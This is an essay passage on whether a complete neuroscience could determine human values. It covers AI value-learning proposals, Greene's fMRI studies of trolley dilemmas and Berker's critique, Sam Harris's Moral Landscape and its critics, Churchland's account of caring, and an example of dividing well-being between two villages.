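Several researchers have suggested ways to give an AI system better starting assumptions about human values. An early proposal, *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016), informally divides human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of culture. The mammalian part relies on the work of Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems that mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Most of these have known locations deep in the brain. An AI system would start with them as a rough guess about what people want, then refine it by observing people.

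This would rule out the strangest interpretations of human behaviour. Starting from the care system, for example, would exclude the idea that parents feed their children by mistake. But rage is on the list too, and a man who is ashamed of his temper does not count it among his values. The engineer's concern for children she will never meet may well draw on the same system that attaches parents to their own. That would help explain her concern but not show whether she should extend it so far. Sarma and Hay do not claim that mammalian values and human values are the same.

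Evolution might also provide a way to tell values from errors. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that values began as internal substitutes for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill the animal. Such mechanisms sometimes fail, as when an animal eats a sweet but poisonous fruit, and biologists can call this a mistake without relying on the animal's behaviour alone. Evolution then added more abstract and far-sighted mechanisms to the old ones. According to Heylighen, the brain never combines their evaluations into a single score. If so, a neuroscientist who searched the engineer's brain for her reward function would not find one, and would have to decide how to combine many partly independent evaluations.

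The standard of error in the berry example is survival and reproduction, which people often disregard on purpose. A couple who use contraception are not making a mistake about sex. By the same standard, the engineer's plan to give up a good salary for other people's children would look like a malfunction. Heylighen does not propose to judge human choices this way. For AI, he expects more from language models, which absorb human values from the texts people write, including values that nobody could list. Such a model could also pick up the shared assumptions that Armstrong hopes to copy. But where people disagree about what counts as a bias, their texts contain the same disagreement.

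A different approach starts from the connections between values. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, observes that he can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, although he knows nothing else about this person. He infers it from other things that almost everyone values, such as health. People want many things only because they expect them to lead to something else they want, so someone who knows a few of a person's basic values and beliefs can work out many others. The total value of an outcome, V(o), is its value for its own sake, r(o), plus the difference it makes to everything else the person cares about:

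> V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's expected effects on other valued outcomes

Suppose Miriam gives catching flu a value of −10 and avoiding it a value of 0. She thinks her risk is 40% without a vaccination and 10% with one. Vaccination reduces her expected loss from 4 to 1, so it is worth 3 to her as a means of avoiding flu. If she gives the sore arm it causes a value of −1, the vaccination's total value is 2, and an observer who knew all this could predict that she would want the vaccination even if she had never considered it.

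This is a good method for extending what we already know about someone's values. It does not overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because reversing all of Miriam's basic values also reverses the values derived from them and leaves the connections between them intact. A Miriam who wanted to catch flu would give the vaccination a value of −2, but if she reliably chose the worse option, she would still get vaccinated. To rule out this possibility, de Font-Reaulx relies on the usual assumption that people act sensibly on their beliefs, and on background knowledge about what they tend to want. A complete neuroscience could supply much of that knowledge, and could show whether Miriam's vaccination plans really depend on her fear of flu.

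De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI system should do for someone who values smoking only because he wrongly believes that it is harmless. A scan could reveal both the desire and the false belief behind it, and might let us predict that he would stop if he learned the truth. Railton's theory would then provide a reason against giving him cigarettes, since a fully informed version of him would not want him to want them. Whether the system should give him one, refuse, or just tell him about lung cancer also depends on how much weight his own choice should get.

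## Brain scans of moral dilemmas and the dispute over what they show

Separating people's values from their mistakes requires a standard for what counts as a mistake. Joshua Greene, a philosopher and neuroscientist at Harvard, thinks science can help find mistakes in moral judgement by showing what produces the judgements. His argument grew out of two dilemmas that philosophers had discussed for decades.

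In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. You can hit a switch that turns it onto another track, where it will kill one. Most people think hitting the switch is acceptable. In the footbridge dilemma, you are standing on a bridge over the track next to a very large stranger, and you can save the five only by pushing him off so that his body stops the trolley. Most people think pushing him is wrong, although in both cases one person would die and five would live.

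Greene calls a judgement consequentialist if it is easy to justify by an act's overall consequences, such as approving of the switch because it saves more lives. He calls a judgement deontological if people naturally justify it by rights or duties, which may hold even when violating them would do more good. Refusing to push the stranger is an example.

The different answers are surprisingly hard to justify. One suggestion is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, while the man on the side track is merely in the way. But most people still approve of turning the trolley when the side track loops back towards the five and only the one man's body would stop it from killing them. In that case, turning the trolley uses him as a means too.

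### The 2001 experiments

Greene and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, tried to explain people's answers without asking whether they were justified. They proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death arouses emotion in a way that the thought of hitting a switch does not. They ran two experiments, each with nine undergraduates who considered sixty dilemmas in an fMRI scanner. Participants had up to 46 seconds to read each dilemma and press a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate".

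Some dilemmas had no moral content, such as whether to travel by bus or train. Two coders divided the moral ones into personal and impersonal. A dilemma counted as personal if the action was likely to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto them. Pushing the man off the footbridge and stealing one person's organs to save five others were therefore personal, while turning the trolley and keeping the money from a lost wallet were impersonal.

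In both experiments, personal dilemmas produced more activity than the others in the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus, which earlier studies had linked to emotion. They produced less activity in parts of the parietal lobe linked to working memory, which holds information in mind during a task. Activity in the right middle frontal gyrus also fell in the first experiment, but not in the second. The sample of eighteen students was small, and activity in a region is only indirect evidence of emotion because one region may have several functions.

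The researchers also expected people who approved of a personal harm to answer slowly, because they would have to overcome an emotional reaction. In the second experiment, people responding to personal dilemmas took 6.8 seconds on average to approve and 5.0 seconds to disapprove. The times did not differ significantly for the other dilemmas.

The predicted difference in response times disappeared when Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2009. The philosopher Selim Berker (2009) explained in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that the personal dilemmas included cases that hardly anyone finds difficult, such as one in which an architect considers pushing an unpleasant boss off a building. Almost everyone quickly said no to these cases, which lowered the average time for disapproving answers. Greene (2010) replied in *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience"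 by Selim Berker*, which he labelled a work in progress. He defends the original statistical test as standard but accepts that the response times add no support to the theory.

### Later scans and patients with brain damage

Greene's team tried again in 2008 without the troublesome dilemmas, and gave people a distracting task while they answered. The distraction slowed consequentialist answers but not deontological ones, which suggests that consequentialist answers take more effort. It did not make consequentialist answers less common, although Berker thinks the theory predicts that it should have.

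Another scanning study, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* by Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, included difficult personal dilemmas. In one, you must decide whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding and killing everyone in hiding. When people approved of such acts, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area linked to reasoning and self-control, was more active. But part of the posterior cingulate, one of the areas researchers had classed as emotional in 2001, was more active too.

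Studies of patients with brain damage are stronger evidence, because a scan of a healthy person cannot show whether emotion affects the answer or merely accompanies it. Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues tested six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a frontal area important for emotion. According to Greene, these patients had an average IQ of 106 but impaired bodily reactions to emotional material and little empathy. They were far more willing than other people to harm one person to save several. Critics objected that many of the dilemmas did not set consequences against duties. Koenigs's team then reanalysed only the five dilemmas that most of a panel of philosophers had accepted, and the difference remained. Mendez and colleagues found that patients with frontotemporal dementia, which damages emotional function, were three times as likely as others to approve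 of pushing the man off the footbridge.

So emotion probably influences these answers, but people wouldn't necessarily judge better with less of it. Berker points out that many patients with this kind of damage make disastrous decisions in their own lives.

### The two-process theory and its critics

Greene explains these results with a two-process theory. Automatic emotional responses mostly produce deontological judgements, conscious reasoning mostly produces consequentialist ones, and the two compete when a case sets off both.

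Philosophers and psychologists still teach and argue about the theory in 2026. Guy Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, thinks that Greene misread the signs of effort in consequentialist answers. He thinks these signs probably come from a kind of moral deliberation that fits badly with utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that counts only well-being. In 2019 Bence Bago and Wim De Neys reported that most people who approved of a sacrifice after deliberating had already approved of it in their first answer, which they gave under time pressure while holding a pattern in memory. If so, consequentialist answers are often automatic too.

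Other psychologists note that someone who won't push the stranger may be obeying a rule against killing or may prefer to do nothing. Their CNI model (for consequences, norms and inaction) separates these motives by adding dilemmas in which a moral rule requires people to act. Philosophers who have applied this research to Greene's theory find serious problems with the theory. There is fairly good evidence that emotion makes people less willing to push the stranger, but much weaker evidence that each type of judgement has its own type of process.

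### From the scans to a debunking argument

In 2001 Greene and colleagues called their conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and said they had not shown any judgement to be right or wrong. Greene later went further, as did the philosopher Peter Singer, who observed that for most of human evolution people could hurt one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. In his view, this is why we react strongly to such violence but not to killing someone by flipping a switch. Singer saw no moral importance in whether a way of killing had been possible for a million years or only for two hundred.

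Their argument has roughly these steps:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. People refuse to push the stranger mainly because of an automatic emotional response. | Brain scans and studies of patients |
| 2. They respond in this way because the harm is personal. | Surveys that compare versions of the case |
| 3. Whether a harm is personal makes no moral difference. | Moral judgement |
| 4. A judgement that depends on something morally irrelevant deserves less trust. | A general principle about evidence |
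| 5. Consequentialist judgements do not have a similar fault. | Disputed, and partly a moral judgement |
| So we should distrust deontological judgements about such cases, but not consequentialist ones. | Follows from steps 2 to 5 |

The scans directly support only the first step, and the conclusion does not need that step. If people refused to push the stranger after an unemotional calculation, but its result still depended on whether the harm was personal, their refusal would be just as suspect.

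### Berker's dilemma

Berker concludes that anyone who wants to draw a moral lesson from the scans faces a dilemma. They can argue directly that a judgement is unreliable because it is emotional or evolved, or rely on a judgement about which features matter morally.

He thinks the direct argument fails. Many philosophers regard emotion as a way of noticing what matters. Someone who felt nothing on seeing children set fire to a dog would not obviously be a better judge of what they were doing. Calling emotional responses mental shortcuts does not help the argument. Psychologists can show that a shortcut misleads people about probability because they can work out the right answer by other means, but in the footbridge case the right answer is itself in dispute. Showing that a response evolved is not enough to discredit it either, because the abilities we use to count deaths and do science also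 evolved, and Greene and Singer rely on both.

The other option is to argue that the judgement depends on something morally irrelevant. This is a better argument, but Berker thinks the neuroscience adds nothing to it. We decide by moral reflection that it doesn't matter whether a harm is personal, and we would decide the same whichever part of the brain was active.

Berker also doubts that "personal" correctly describes what people respond to. In a case invented by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people sit on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. You can push the turntable to swing them clear, but it will crush a bystander. This is a personal harm by the 2001 test, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. The feature people really respond to may turn out to matter morally once researchers identify it. Deontologists can also fault consequentialist judgements for ignoring the fact that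 saving five people does not compensate the one who dies.

Berker accepts that neuroscience can provide clues. If a brain region active during the footbridge dilemma were known from other settings to distinguish intended from unintended acts, researchers could check whether intention explains people's answers. He then imagines the best case for Greene, in which a region that is active whenever people make a certain mistake in logic is also active when they judge that infanticide is wrong. This overlap would not justify infanticide, but it might lead us to look for a similar mistake in our moral thinking. If we found one, Berker says, the mistake would discredit the judgement, and the scan would only have helped us find it.

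### Juries, trapdoors and incest

Greene agrees with Berker that no moral conclusion follows from science alone (the is-ought gap), but argues that science can still help us reach moral conclusions. For example, studies show that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in capital cases. If we add the premise that race ought not to affect them, it follows that some of these decisions are unfair. That premise is moral, but we also need the studies to reach the conclusion.

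He thinks the footbridge works in the same way. In 2009 he and his colleagues asked separate groups about four versions of the case:

| How the stranger falls | People who approve |
|---|---|
| You push him with your hands | 31% |
| You push him with a pole | 33% |
| You open a trapdoor with a switch beside him | 59% |
| You open the trapdoor with a switch elsewhere | 63% |

It mattered whether you used the strength of your own muscles on the man, which Greene calls personal force. Neither touch nor distance made a significant difference. Some people may have doubted that pushing would stop the trolley, but when the researchers allowed for such doubts, the gap between the footbridge and switch dilemmas shrank by only about 10%. Hardly any philosopher, deontologist or not, would say that personal force matters in itself.

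This is a good answer to the charge that science contributes nothing. But the useful evidence comes from a questionnaire, and Greene accepts that his argument does not depend on neuroscience. Peter Königs finds this somewhat anticlimactic after so much attention to the brain (*On the normative insignificance of neuroscience and dual-process theory*, 2018).

The survey also proves less than Greene would like. More than a third of respondents disapproved even when the switch was far away, so personal force cannot explain their answer. If pushing the stranger and dropping him through a trapdoor deserve the same verdict, a consequentialist would conclude that people are too strict about pushing, while a deontologist would conclude that they are too lenient about trapdoors.

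In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene calls this way of using science the direct route and illustrates it with a harder case. Joe and Jane are siblings who grew up apart, met as adults and fell in love, and they take precautions against having children. Suppose our aversion to incest evolved to prevent genetic disease. Greene argues that we ought not to condemn Joe and Jane if this aversion is what makes their relationship seem wrong, disease is not a risk, and we have no other reason to condemn them.

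Micah Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, replies that we don't need the evolutionary story to judge Joe and Jane. Perhaps incest always damages an important boundary within families. If that or some other reason is good enough, we should condemn them wherever our aversion came from. If we can find no good reason, we should probably stop condemning them, and we can reach that conclusion without science.

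Lott's reply works for people who base their view on a reason they can state. But many moral judgements don't rest on a further reason. Most people are surer that torturing someone for fun is wrong than of any principle that might explain why, and they are entitled to give that conviction some weight. If the fact that an act seems wrong is some evidence that it is, then it matters whether the act would have seemed wrong even if it weren't. The Parkinson's patient had grounds to discount his urge to gamble for the same reason. Science can therefore weaken the case against Joe and Jane, provided we also accept that people would have felt the aversion whether or not relationships like theirs were wrong.

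### Whether to trust automatic responses to new problems

The two-process theory matters more to what Greene calls the indirect route. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and work well for ordinary photographs, but a photographer who tries something new has to adjust the camera by hand. In the same way, emotional responses work well only if trial and error has shaped them, through genetic inheritance, culture or personal experience. It would be a "cognitive miracle" if they also worked well on problems we have too little experience with. Greene concludes that we should rely less on automatic responses and more on conscious reasoning for these problems.

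Greene suggests two signs that a problem is unfamiliar. Either it comes from recent cultural developments, or people disagree about what to do without appearing to disagree about the non-moral facts. He counts the trolley cases as unfamiliar. Since the theory links deontological judgements to automatic responses, he thinks we should trust those judgements less in such cases.

One of Greene's main examples is close to the engineer's decision. We feel that we must rescue a child who is drowning in front of us, but feel little obligation to save a distant stranger, even at small cost. Our ancestors could not help a child on another continent, so it is not surprising that we lack a strong feeling about it. He thinks this lack of feeling is a major obstacle to ending poverty.

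Deontologists may answer that they reason too. Greene suspects they are mostly finding principles to fit what they already feel. He once compared them to a woman who says she chooses men for their wit and kindness, although their height predicts her choices perfectly. Lott notes that this comparison no longer fits, because Greene now accepts that people's answers depend partly on whether the victim is used as a means, which deontologists have always said matters.

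The philosopher Warren Quinn argued that someone who harms a person as a means treats the victim as material for his own plans. Quinn thought this was a wrong beyond the harm itself, because it violates an ideal of free and equal people who involve one another only in purposes they can share. Lott argues that we can judge whether this is a good reason to distinguish harming someone as a means from harming them as a side effect without knowing which brain process first made the distinction attractive.

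Greene could say that Quinn's ideal appeals to us only because of the same automatic responses. Lott replies that no experiment has shown this. Even if one did, consequentialists would not be in a much better position. They too need a starting point, perhaps that more well-being is better than less, and Greene admits that this rests on an intuition. He thinks it is a different sort of intuition because it concerns a general principle rather than a particular act. That may be true, but someone would still have to show that intuitions about general principles are more reliable.

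Königs objects that the indirect route concerns the best means to goals we have already chosen. Almost everyone wants to avoid nuclear war and disastrous climate change, so it is reasonable to ask which ways of thinking would help. But in the footbridge dilemma, people disagree about whether saving the most lives is the right goal. In *The science of morality and its normative implications*, Bruni, Mameli and Rini (2014) raise a similar problem for every theory that promises better moral thinking through science. If "better" means morally better, the theory needs a moral standard to start from. If it means more useful to society, the theory's supporters need evidence of how such thinking affects real societies, which is hard to collect.

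Königs also questions how well trial and error trains moral responses. Someone who is wrong about capital punishment may never find out, unlike a child who touches a hot stove. Some moral rules may also have spread because they suited the powerful. On this view, even our responses to familiar problems may be poorly trained. But people who reason consciously about a new moral problem get no clearer feedback when they are wrong, so the lack of feedback is a reason to be less confident in both our trained responses and our reasoning.

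The idea of an unfamiliar problem is also hard to apply, and Michael Dale (2020) criticises it at length in *Neurons and normativity*. To judge whether our experience of a problem is adequate, we would need to know what experience shaped our response and which features of the problem we are responding to. For instance, pushing someone off a bridge is a very old kind of violence, but doing so to stop a trolley is not. If we are responding to the violence, we have plenty of relevant experience.

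### When brain data could discredit a judgement

A complete neuroscience could reveal much more than today's scanners. Suppose a juror votes to convict and sincerely denies that the defendant's race influenced the vote. Neither a questionnaire nor studies of thousands of juries could prove the juror wrong, but a full account of the juror's brain might show that the juror would have voted to acquit a defendant of another race on the same evidence. The vote would then deserve no weight. Berker is right that this conclusion also requires the moral premise that race is irrelevant to guilt, but he underrates how much neuroscience may still contribute once we have that premise.

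It may also be possible to discredit a judgement without knowing what feature it depends on. If a pattern of brain activity had accompanied errors in logic and arithmetic thousands of times, and never a correct answer, finding it behind a moral judgement would be a reason to worry, even before anyone had located the error. Berker's infanticide case shows how weak this evidence would be on its own. To establish that the pattern also signals moral errors, researchers would need a list of moral judgements they already knew to be wrong.

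In both cases, brain data can discredit a moral judgement only with the help of a premise that does not come from a scan. The premise is either that the feature behind the judgement has no bearing on whether it is right, or that the process behind it is a poor guide to what is right. People readily accept such a premise about race or muscle power. If a scan showed that someone refused to push the stranger only because it meant using their own strength, they would have good reason to reconsider. If it showed that they refused because they would be using him as a means, the scan would have identified their reason correctly, but they would still have to decide whether Quinn was right about it.

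The engineer might find that she cares less about children with malaria than about her daughter, partly because they are far away and partly because they are not hers. She would probably agree that distance should not matter and try to correct for it, but she would be much less likely to agree that it should not matter whether a child is hers. A consequentialist who thought she was wrong about that could not persuade her by pointing to the scan.

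## Sam Harris's claim that science can determine values

Greene accepts that science needs a moral premise before it can support a moral conclusion. Sam Harris, an American writer with a doctorate in neuroscience, thinks the premise is so secure that scientists need not apologise for assuming it. Harris, in *The Moral Landscape*, a book published in 2010, begins with an Albanian tradition that lets a murdered man's family kill any male relative of the murderer. Boys who have done nothing wrong spend years hiding at home. Most scientists would say that they can describe this custom but not judge it. Harris thinks that science can judge it, for these reasons:

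Sam Harris argues that questions about values are really questions about the well-being of conscious creatures. He claims that human well-being depends entirely on events in the world and states of the brain, and that science can, in principle, discover the facts about both. He concludes that questions about values have right and wrong answers, which science can in principle discover.

Harris claims that questions of value have correct answers in principle, even if nobody can find them in practice. Similarly, there is a correct number of people whom mosquitoes have bitten in the last minute, though nobody could find it out. The title of his book *The Moral Landscape* refers to an imaginary space of possible outcomes, in which height stands for well-being. The landscape may have many peaks, but some outcomes are still bad, just as there are many healthy diets but some foods are poisonous.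 Harris also accepts that moral rules can have exceptions. Chess players should usually avoid losing their queen, but giving it up is occasionally the best move.

### The worst possible misery

The second and third steps are fairly safe, so the argument depends mostly on the first. Harris defends it by asking readers to imagine the worst possible misery for everyone. In *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape* (2011), he claims that calling this situation "bad" is like calling a self-contradictory argument "illogical", and that anyone who disagrees isn't making sense. If it is bad, he argues, other situations are better, and the laws of nature determine which actions lead to them.

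The philosopher Thomas Nagel agreed in a review that such a world would be worse than a happy one, and found this as obvious as that elephants are larger than mice. But he thought that some value judgements are just true, without any physical fact to make them so.

The example of a world of universal agony is a good answer to someone who says that nothing is better than anything else, but it does much less to show that only well-being matters. Such a world would also lack justice, friendship and knowledge, so people who value these for their own sake will call it bad too. Their agreement about the worst case doesn't show which standard they used, and they may rank less extreme cases quite differently from people who value only well-being.

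### Belief in the brain scanner

Harris also cites his own brain-imaging research. For *Functional Neuroimaging of Belief, Disbelief, and Uncertainty* (2007), Harris, Sheth and Cohen scanned fourteen adults with fMRI while they read short statements and pressed a button to mark each one true, false or undecidable. Each person had three seven-minute scans, with about a hundred statements in each. The statements covered mathematics, geography, religion, ethics and the participants' own lives. One, reprinted in Scientific American, was "62 can be evenly divided by 9".

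The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area damaged in Koenigs's patients, gave a stronger signal when people judged a statement true than when they judged it false. Harris and colleagues found a similar pattern for ethical and mathematical statements. In a second experiment, *The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief* (2009), Harris, Kaplan and colleagues scanned fifteen committed Christians and fifteen nonbelievers. The same area responded more to statements people believed, whether about the Virgin Birth or Alexander the Great.

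In the book's chapter on belief, Harris takes the first result as a challenge to the distinction between facts and values. He asks how scientific and ethical judgements can have nothing in common if believing that the sun is a star is much like believing that cruelty is wrong.

Ethical and mathematical beliefs do have something in common, since people accept both. But in the second experiment, Christians accepted that Jesus really performed miracles and nonbelievers rejected it, so one group must have been wrong. The area responded to belief in both groups, so its activity shows that someone believes a statement but not that the statement is true. The first experiment also could not show that ethical and mathematical beliefs are the same kind of state, because its method would have missed differences between types of belief, as Harris and colleagues acknowledge.

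In a brain-scanning study, Theriault, Waytz and colleagues (2017) found that people saw moral claims as more like preferences than facts, and that moral claims and preferences produced similar activity in an area involved in understanding other people. If Harris's result were evidence that there are moral facts, this one would presumably be evidence that there are not. Neither result is good evidence about whether moral facts exist, because the way a brain processes a claim does not determine what would make the claim true.

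Harris makes a better argument, which doesn't rely on brain scans, in *Brain Science and Human Values* (2008). He observes that someone who believes cruelty is wrong also thinks other people in the same position should agree, whereas most of us don't think others should share our taste in ice cream. This is a fair description of moral belief, but expecting agreement doesn't show that a belief is true, since people who believed in witches expected it too.

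### Where the premise enters

Suppose researchers measured the Albanian boys' fear, their loneliness and the harm to their education. A defender of the feud could accept every measurement and reply that a family's honour matters more than its happiness. Harris would have to answer that only well-being matters. That is the first step of his argument, and the is-ought gap affects his theory here because none of the measurements would have tested that step.

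In *Science Cannot Determine Human Values*, Brian Earp (2016) calls the first step in Harris's argument a philosophical premise and a value judgement. He says science can then supply relevant facts, as it always could. Russell Blackford (2010) warmly recommends *The Moral Landscape* in his *Book review*, but he too finds an "ought" built into the book's foundations. In *Can Science Determine Moral Values?*, Whitley Kaufman (2012) complains that people who try to build a scientific ethics treat religion as their only rival and pay too little attention to moral philosophy.

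Harris could try to make the premise true by defining "morally right" as "producing the most well-being overall". Blackford explains why this would not help. Suppose Alice must choose between two actions, one of which would produce slightly more well-being overall but cause her child considerable suffering. If we tell her that this action is morally right, then on the proposed definition we have told her only that it would produce the most well-being, which she already knew. She can still ask why she should do it without being mistaken about any fact. Moore makes the same point about "good" in his open question argument.

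Blackford also argues that no value binds people independently of what they care about. One can accept his objection to the definition without accepting this further claim. Nagel, for example, believes in moral truths but does not expect to find them by measurement.

In *Clarifying the Moral Landscape* (2014), Harris answers that nobody is under an obligation to be good. He thinks "You shouldn't lie" is another way of saying that lying complicates people's lives, destroys reputations and undermines trust. This makes his theory easier to defend but much less useful to Alice. She could learn from science where each choice leads, believe all of it, and still protect her child. Harris describes making a similar choice in buying his daughter a birthday present, although the money could do more good for poorer children. He suspects few people would blame him.

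Harris imagines a painless "firmware update" to the brain for people whose desires are incompatible with everyone else's happiness. He supposes they would then see that they had been wrong because they had not known what they were missing. But a different update might make them just as sure that they had been right all along, so whoever chose the update would need a standard for choosing, as with the Dutch Parkinson's patient's two settings.

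### The comparison with science and medicine

Harris's main reply is that every science rests on values it cannot prove. If someone doesn't care about evidence, a scientist cannot give them a reason to start caring, because any reason would rely on evidence or logic. Medicine similarly assumes that health is worth having. Harris asks his critics to replace "well-being" with "health" in their objections and see whether they would still object.

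Some of the objections look weak after this change. Critics say that nobody can define or measure well-being precisely, but health is vague too. A thirty-inch vertical jump is no cause for concern in a middle-aged writer, but a basketball player who used to jump forty inches should probably see a doctor. Critics also say that Harris could never persuade someone who doesn't care about well-being, but medicine isn't false just because some people reject it.

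The objection to the premise itself is harder to answer. In August 2013 Harris offered $2,000 for the best refutation of his book in under a thousand words, and $20,000 if it changed his mind. Blackford judged the contest, which drew more than four hundred essays, and chose one by Ryan Born, who had taught philosophy at Georgia State University. Born argued that Harris's basic value was not a scientific finding, and Blackford reported that many other entrants had argued the same.

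Born argued that respect for evidence guides how scientists choose between theories but does not determine which theory will win. Harris chooses the theory in advance by declaring that only well-being has value in itself and that we ought to maximise it. Medicine also differs from ethics, because it is hard to imagine medicine without the aim of health, whereas some serious moral theories do not make well-being the highest good. If a science of morality is like physics, Born wrote, its practitioners should work out the correct theory, as physicists have to.

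Harris was not persuaded. He had planned a longer exchange with Born, moderated by Blackford, but the three could not produce a text worth publishing. In his published reply, he says that his premise leaves a great deal open, because there may be peaks of well-being that nobody has imagined. He also thinks that the rival theories tacitly depend on well-being, since nobody would defend Kant's moral law if following it reliably made everyone miserable.

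That is probably true, but it shows only that well-being matters to everyone, not that nothing else does. Suppose two doctors disagree about whether to lie to a dying woman who has asked for the truth. A perfect scan shows that she would be happier with the lie, would never discover it, and nobody else would be affected. Both doctors accept the scan, but one would still lie and the other still thinks she is entitled to an honest answer. Two astronomers who disagree about a planet can hope that a better telescope will settle the matter, because both can agree to respect evidence without conceding anything in advance. The doctor who favours honesty could not accept Harris's premise without conceding the point in dispute. The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Sam Harris Responds* (2010), allows that people who share moral assumptions can reason together much as scientists do, but observes that we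 don't all share them.

The comparison with medicine may even help Harris's critics. After Harris published his reply to Blackford, a reader of the blog Why Evolution Is True pointed out that John Stuart Mill had used the same analogy in *Utilitarianism*. Mill wrote that we prove medicine good by showing that it leads to health, and then asked, "but how is it possible to prove that health is good?" He took this to show that nobody can directly prove an ultimate end.

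Medicine also leaves many decisions to patients. A surgeon may tell an opera singer that an operation would add five years to her life but ruin her voice. The surgeon can be right about everything concerning her health without knowing whether she should have the operation. A science of well-being would leave similar decisions open if anything besides well-being were worth caring about. Harris could reply that "well-being" covers everything worth caring about, including her singing. But then scientists could not measure her well-being until someone had decided what it included and how much each part counted.

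Harris sometimes uses "science" to mean any honest attempt to understand reality, so a plumber testing a pipe is thinking like a scientist. When Richard Dawkins asked him in Oxford what neurophysiology added to moral philosophy, he answered that there was no frontier between science and philosophy. Earp, who was in the audience, replies that on this definition Harris claims in his book only that philosophy and facts together can tell us about morality, which nobody had denied. Harris considers the choice of word a matter of semantics. But it matters a good deal to someone who expects a complete neuroscience to answer questions of value, because neuroscience would not supply the philosophy. Even Richard Carrier, who defends a version of the same thesis, thinks Harris has done a poor job of explaining how science could tell us which consequences to value.

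### Goodness as a natural property

Other naturalists answer Moore more carefully. They accept that "good" does not mean the same as any scientific description, but deny that goodness must therefore be something beyond nature. People in 1700 understood the word "water", but thinking about its meaning would not have told them that water is H2O. Chemists discovered that by investigating what water is made of. Goodness might likewise be identical with some natural property, even though we can ask whether a thing with that property is good.

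In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Richard Boyd suggested that goodness consists of a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as health, friendship and control over one's own life, together with whatever makes them support one another. Kaufman argues in *Poetic Naturalism* that people with a purely naturalistic worldview have no good reason to give up objective morality.

If Boyd is right, a complete neuroscience could settle a great deal. With help from the social sciences, researchers could test whether each of the engineer's two careers is good, much as a chemist tests whether a clear liquid is water. They would learn a fact about what is worth valuing, not just about what she values.

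First, though, someone would have to establish that goodness is this property. Chemists knew they were looking for whatever explains why the stuff in rivers boils, freezes and dissolves salt. Goodness might similarly explain why some communities last and their members are content, and researchers could look for the property responsible. But most people also expect what is good to be worth pursuing, and experiments of this kind don't test whether the property is worth pursuing.

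Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a related difficulty in the early 1990s. In their thought experiment, the inhabitants of a distant planet use "good" to guide their choices, much as we do, but their use of the word tracks respect for rights, while ours tracks well-being. If "good" worked like "water", they would be talking about a different property, and we would have no disagreement with them. Yet if they refused to sacrifice one person to save five and we were willing to, we would seem to disagree. Some naturalists reply that our reactions to imaginary planets are poor evidence about how words work.

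### Churchland on caring and problem-solving

In *Braintrust* (2011), Patricia Churchland, who helped found neurophilosophy, starts from the fact that young mammals die without care, rather than looking for a property that "good" names. On her account, brain systems that make an animal look after itself came to make it look after its offspring too, and in some species its mate and companions. The hormone oxytocin is important to this account. Prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, have more oxytocin receptors in certain reward areas of the brain than related voles that do not pair this way. The details have become less certain since 2023, when Kristen Berendzen and colleagues reported that prairie voles bred without working oxytocin receptors still form pairs.

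In *The Nature of Moral Motivation* (2019), Churchland says that humans share this basis for morality with other mammals and birds, and that no part of the human brain is reserved for it. Rewards and group customs then shape caring into particular habits, such as knowing when a lie is acceptable.

Churchland accepts the is-ought gap, but thinks people rarely decide what to do by deduction. They have a practical problem, such as how to care for an ageing parent without neglecting their children, and look for a solution that satisfies as many of their concerns as possible. Facts help them find one because they already have those concerns. Churchland admits that neuroscientists still understand very little about how the brain finds such solutions.

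On this view, a complete neuroscience could explain why the engineer cares about her daughter and about strangers, how she came to feel she owes them something, and which arrangements she could live with for thirty years. It could not show that a solution was right independently of the concerns it satisfied. Those concerns might also be too narrow. A group of slave-owners could solve their problems with one another very well while ignoring their slaves. Churchland can correctly reply that the slaves have concerns too, but saying that those concerns must count is a moral judgement.

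### One clinic or two

Harris asks what a complete understanding of how conscious beings thrive and suffer could possibly leave out. One answer is how to divide well-being between them. Suppose the malaria charity works in two villages of a hundred people each, one by a river and one in the hills. It can build either one large clinic by the river, which the hill villagers cannot reach, or a small one in each village. Complete neuroscience has produced a perfect scale of lifetime well-being from 0 to 100, and everyone within a village would have the same score. The scores account for the effects of any envy, guilt or resentment the choice would cause.

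| Policy | Each river villager | Each hill villager | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large clinic | 90 | 20 | 11,000 |
| Two small clinics | 55 | 50 | 10,500 |

Measurement settles every number in the table. It would also expose a bad plan, such as one that left the river villagers at 50 and the hill villagers at 20, since both existing plans are at least as good for everyone and better for someone. But it does not show which of the two to choose. Building two clinics instead of one costs each river villager 35 points and gives each hill villager 30. Let w be the weight of a point for a hill villager, where a point for a river villager counts as 1. Two clinics are better if:

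> 30w > 35, or w > 1.17 (approximately)

Someone who counts every point equally should build the large clinic, but someone who thinks a point matters at least a fifth more when it goes to a person who would otherwise be badly off should build two. They can disagree about this while agreeing on every fact about both villages, including every fact about the villagers' brains.

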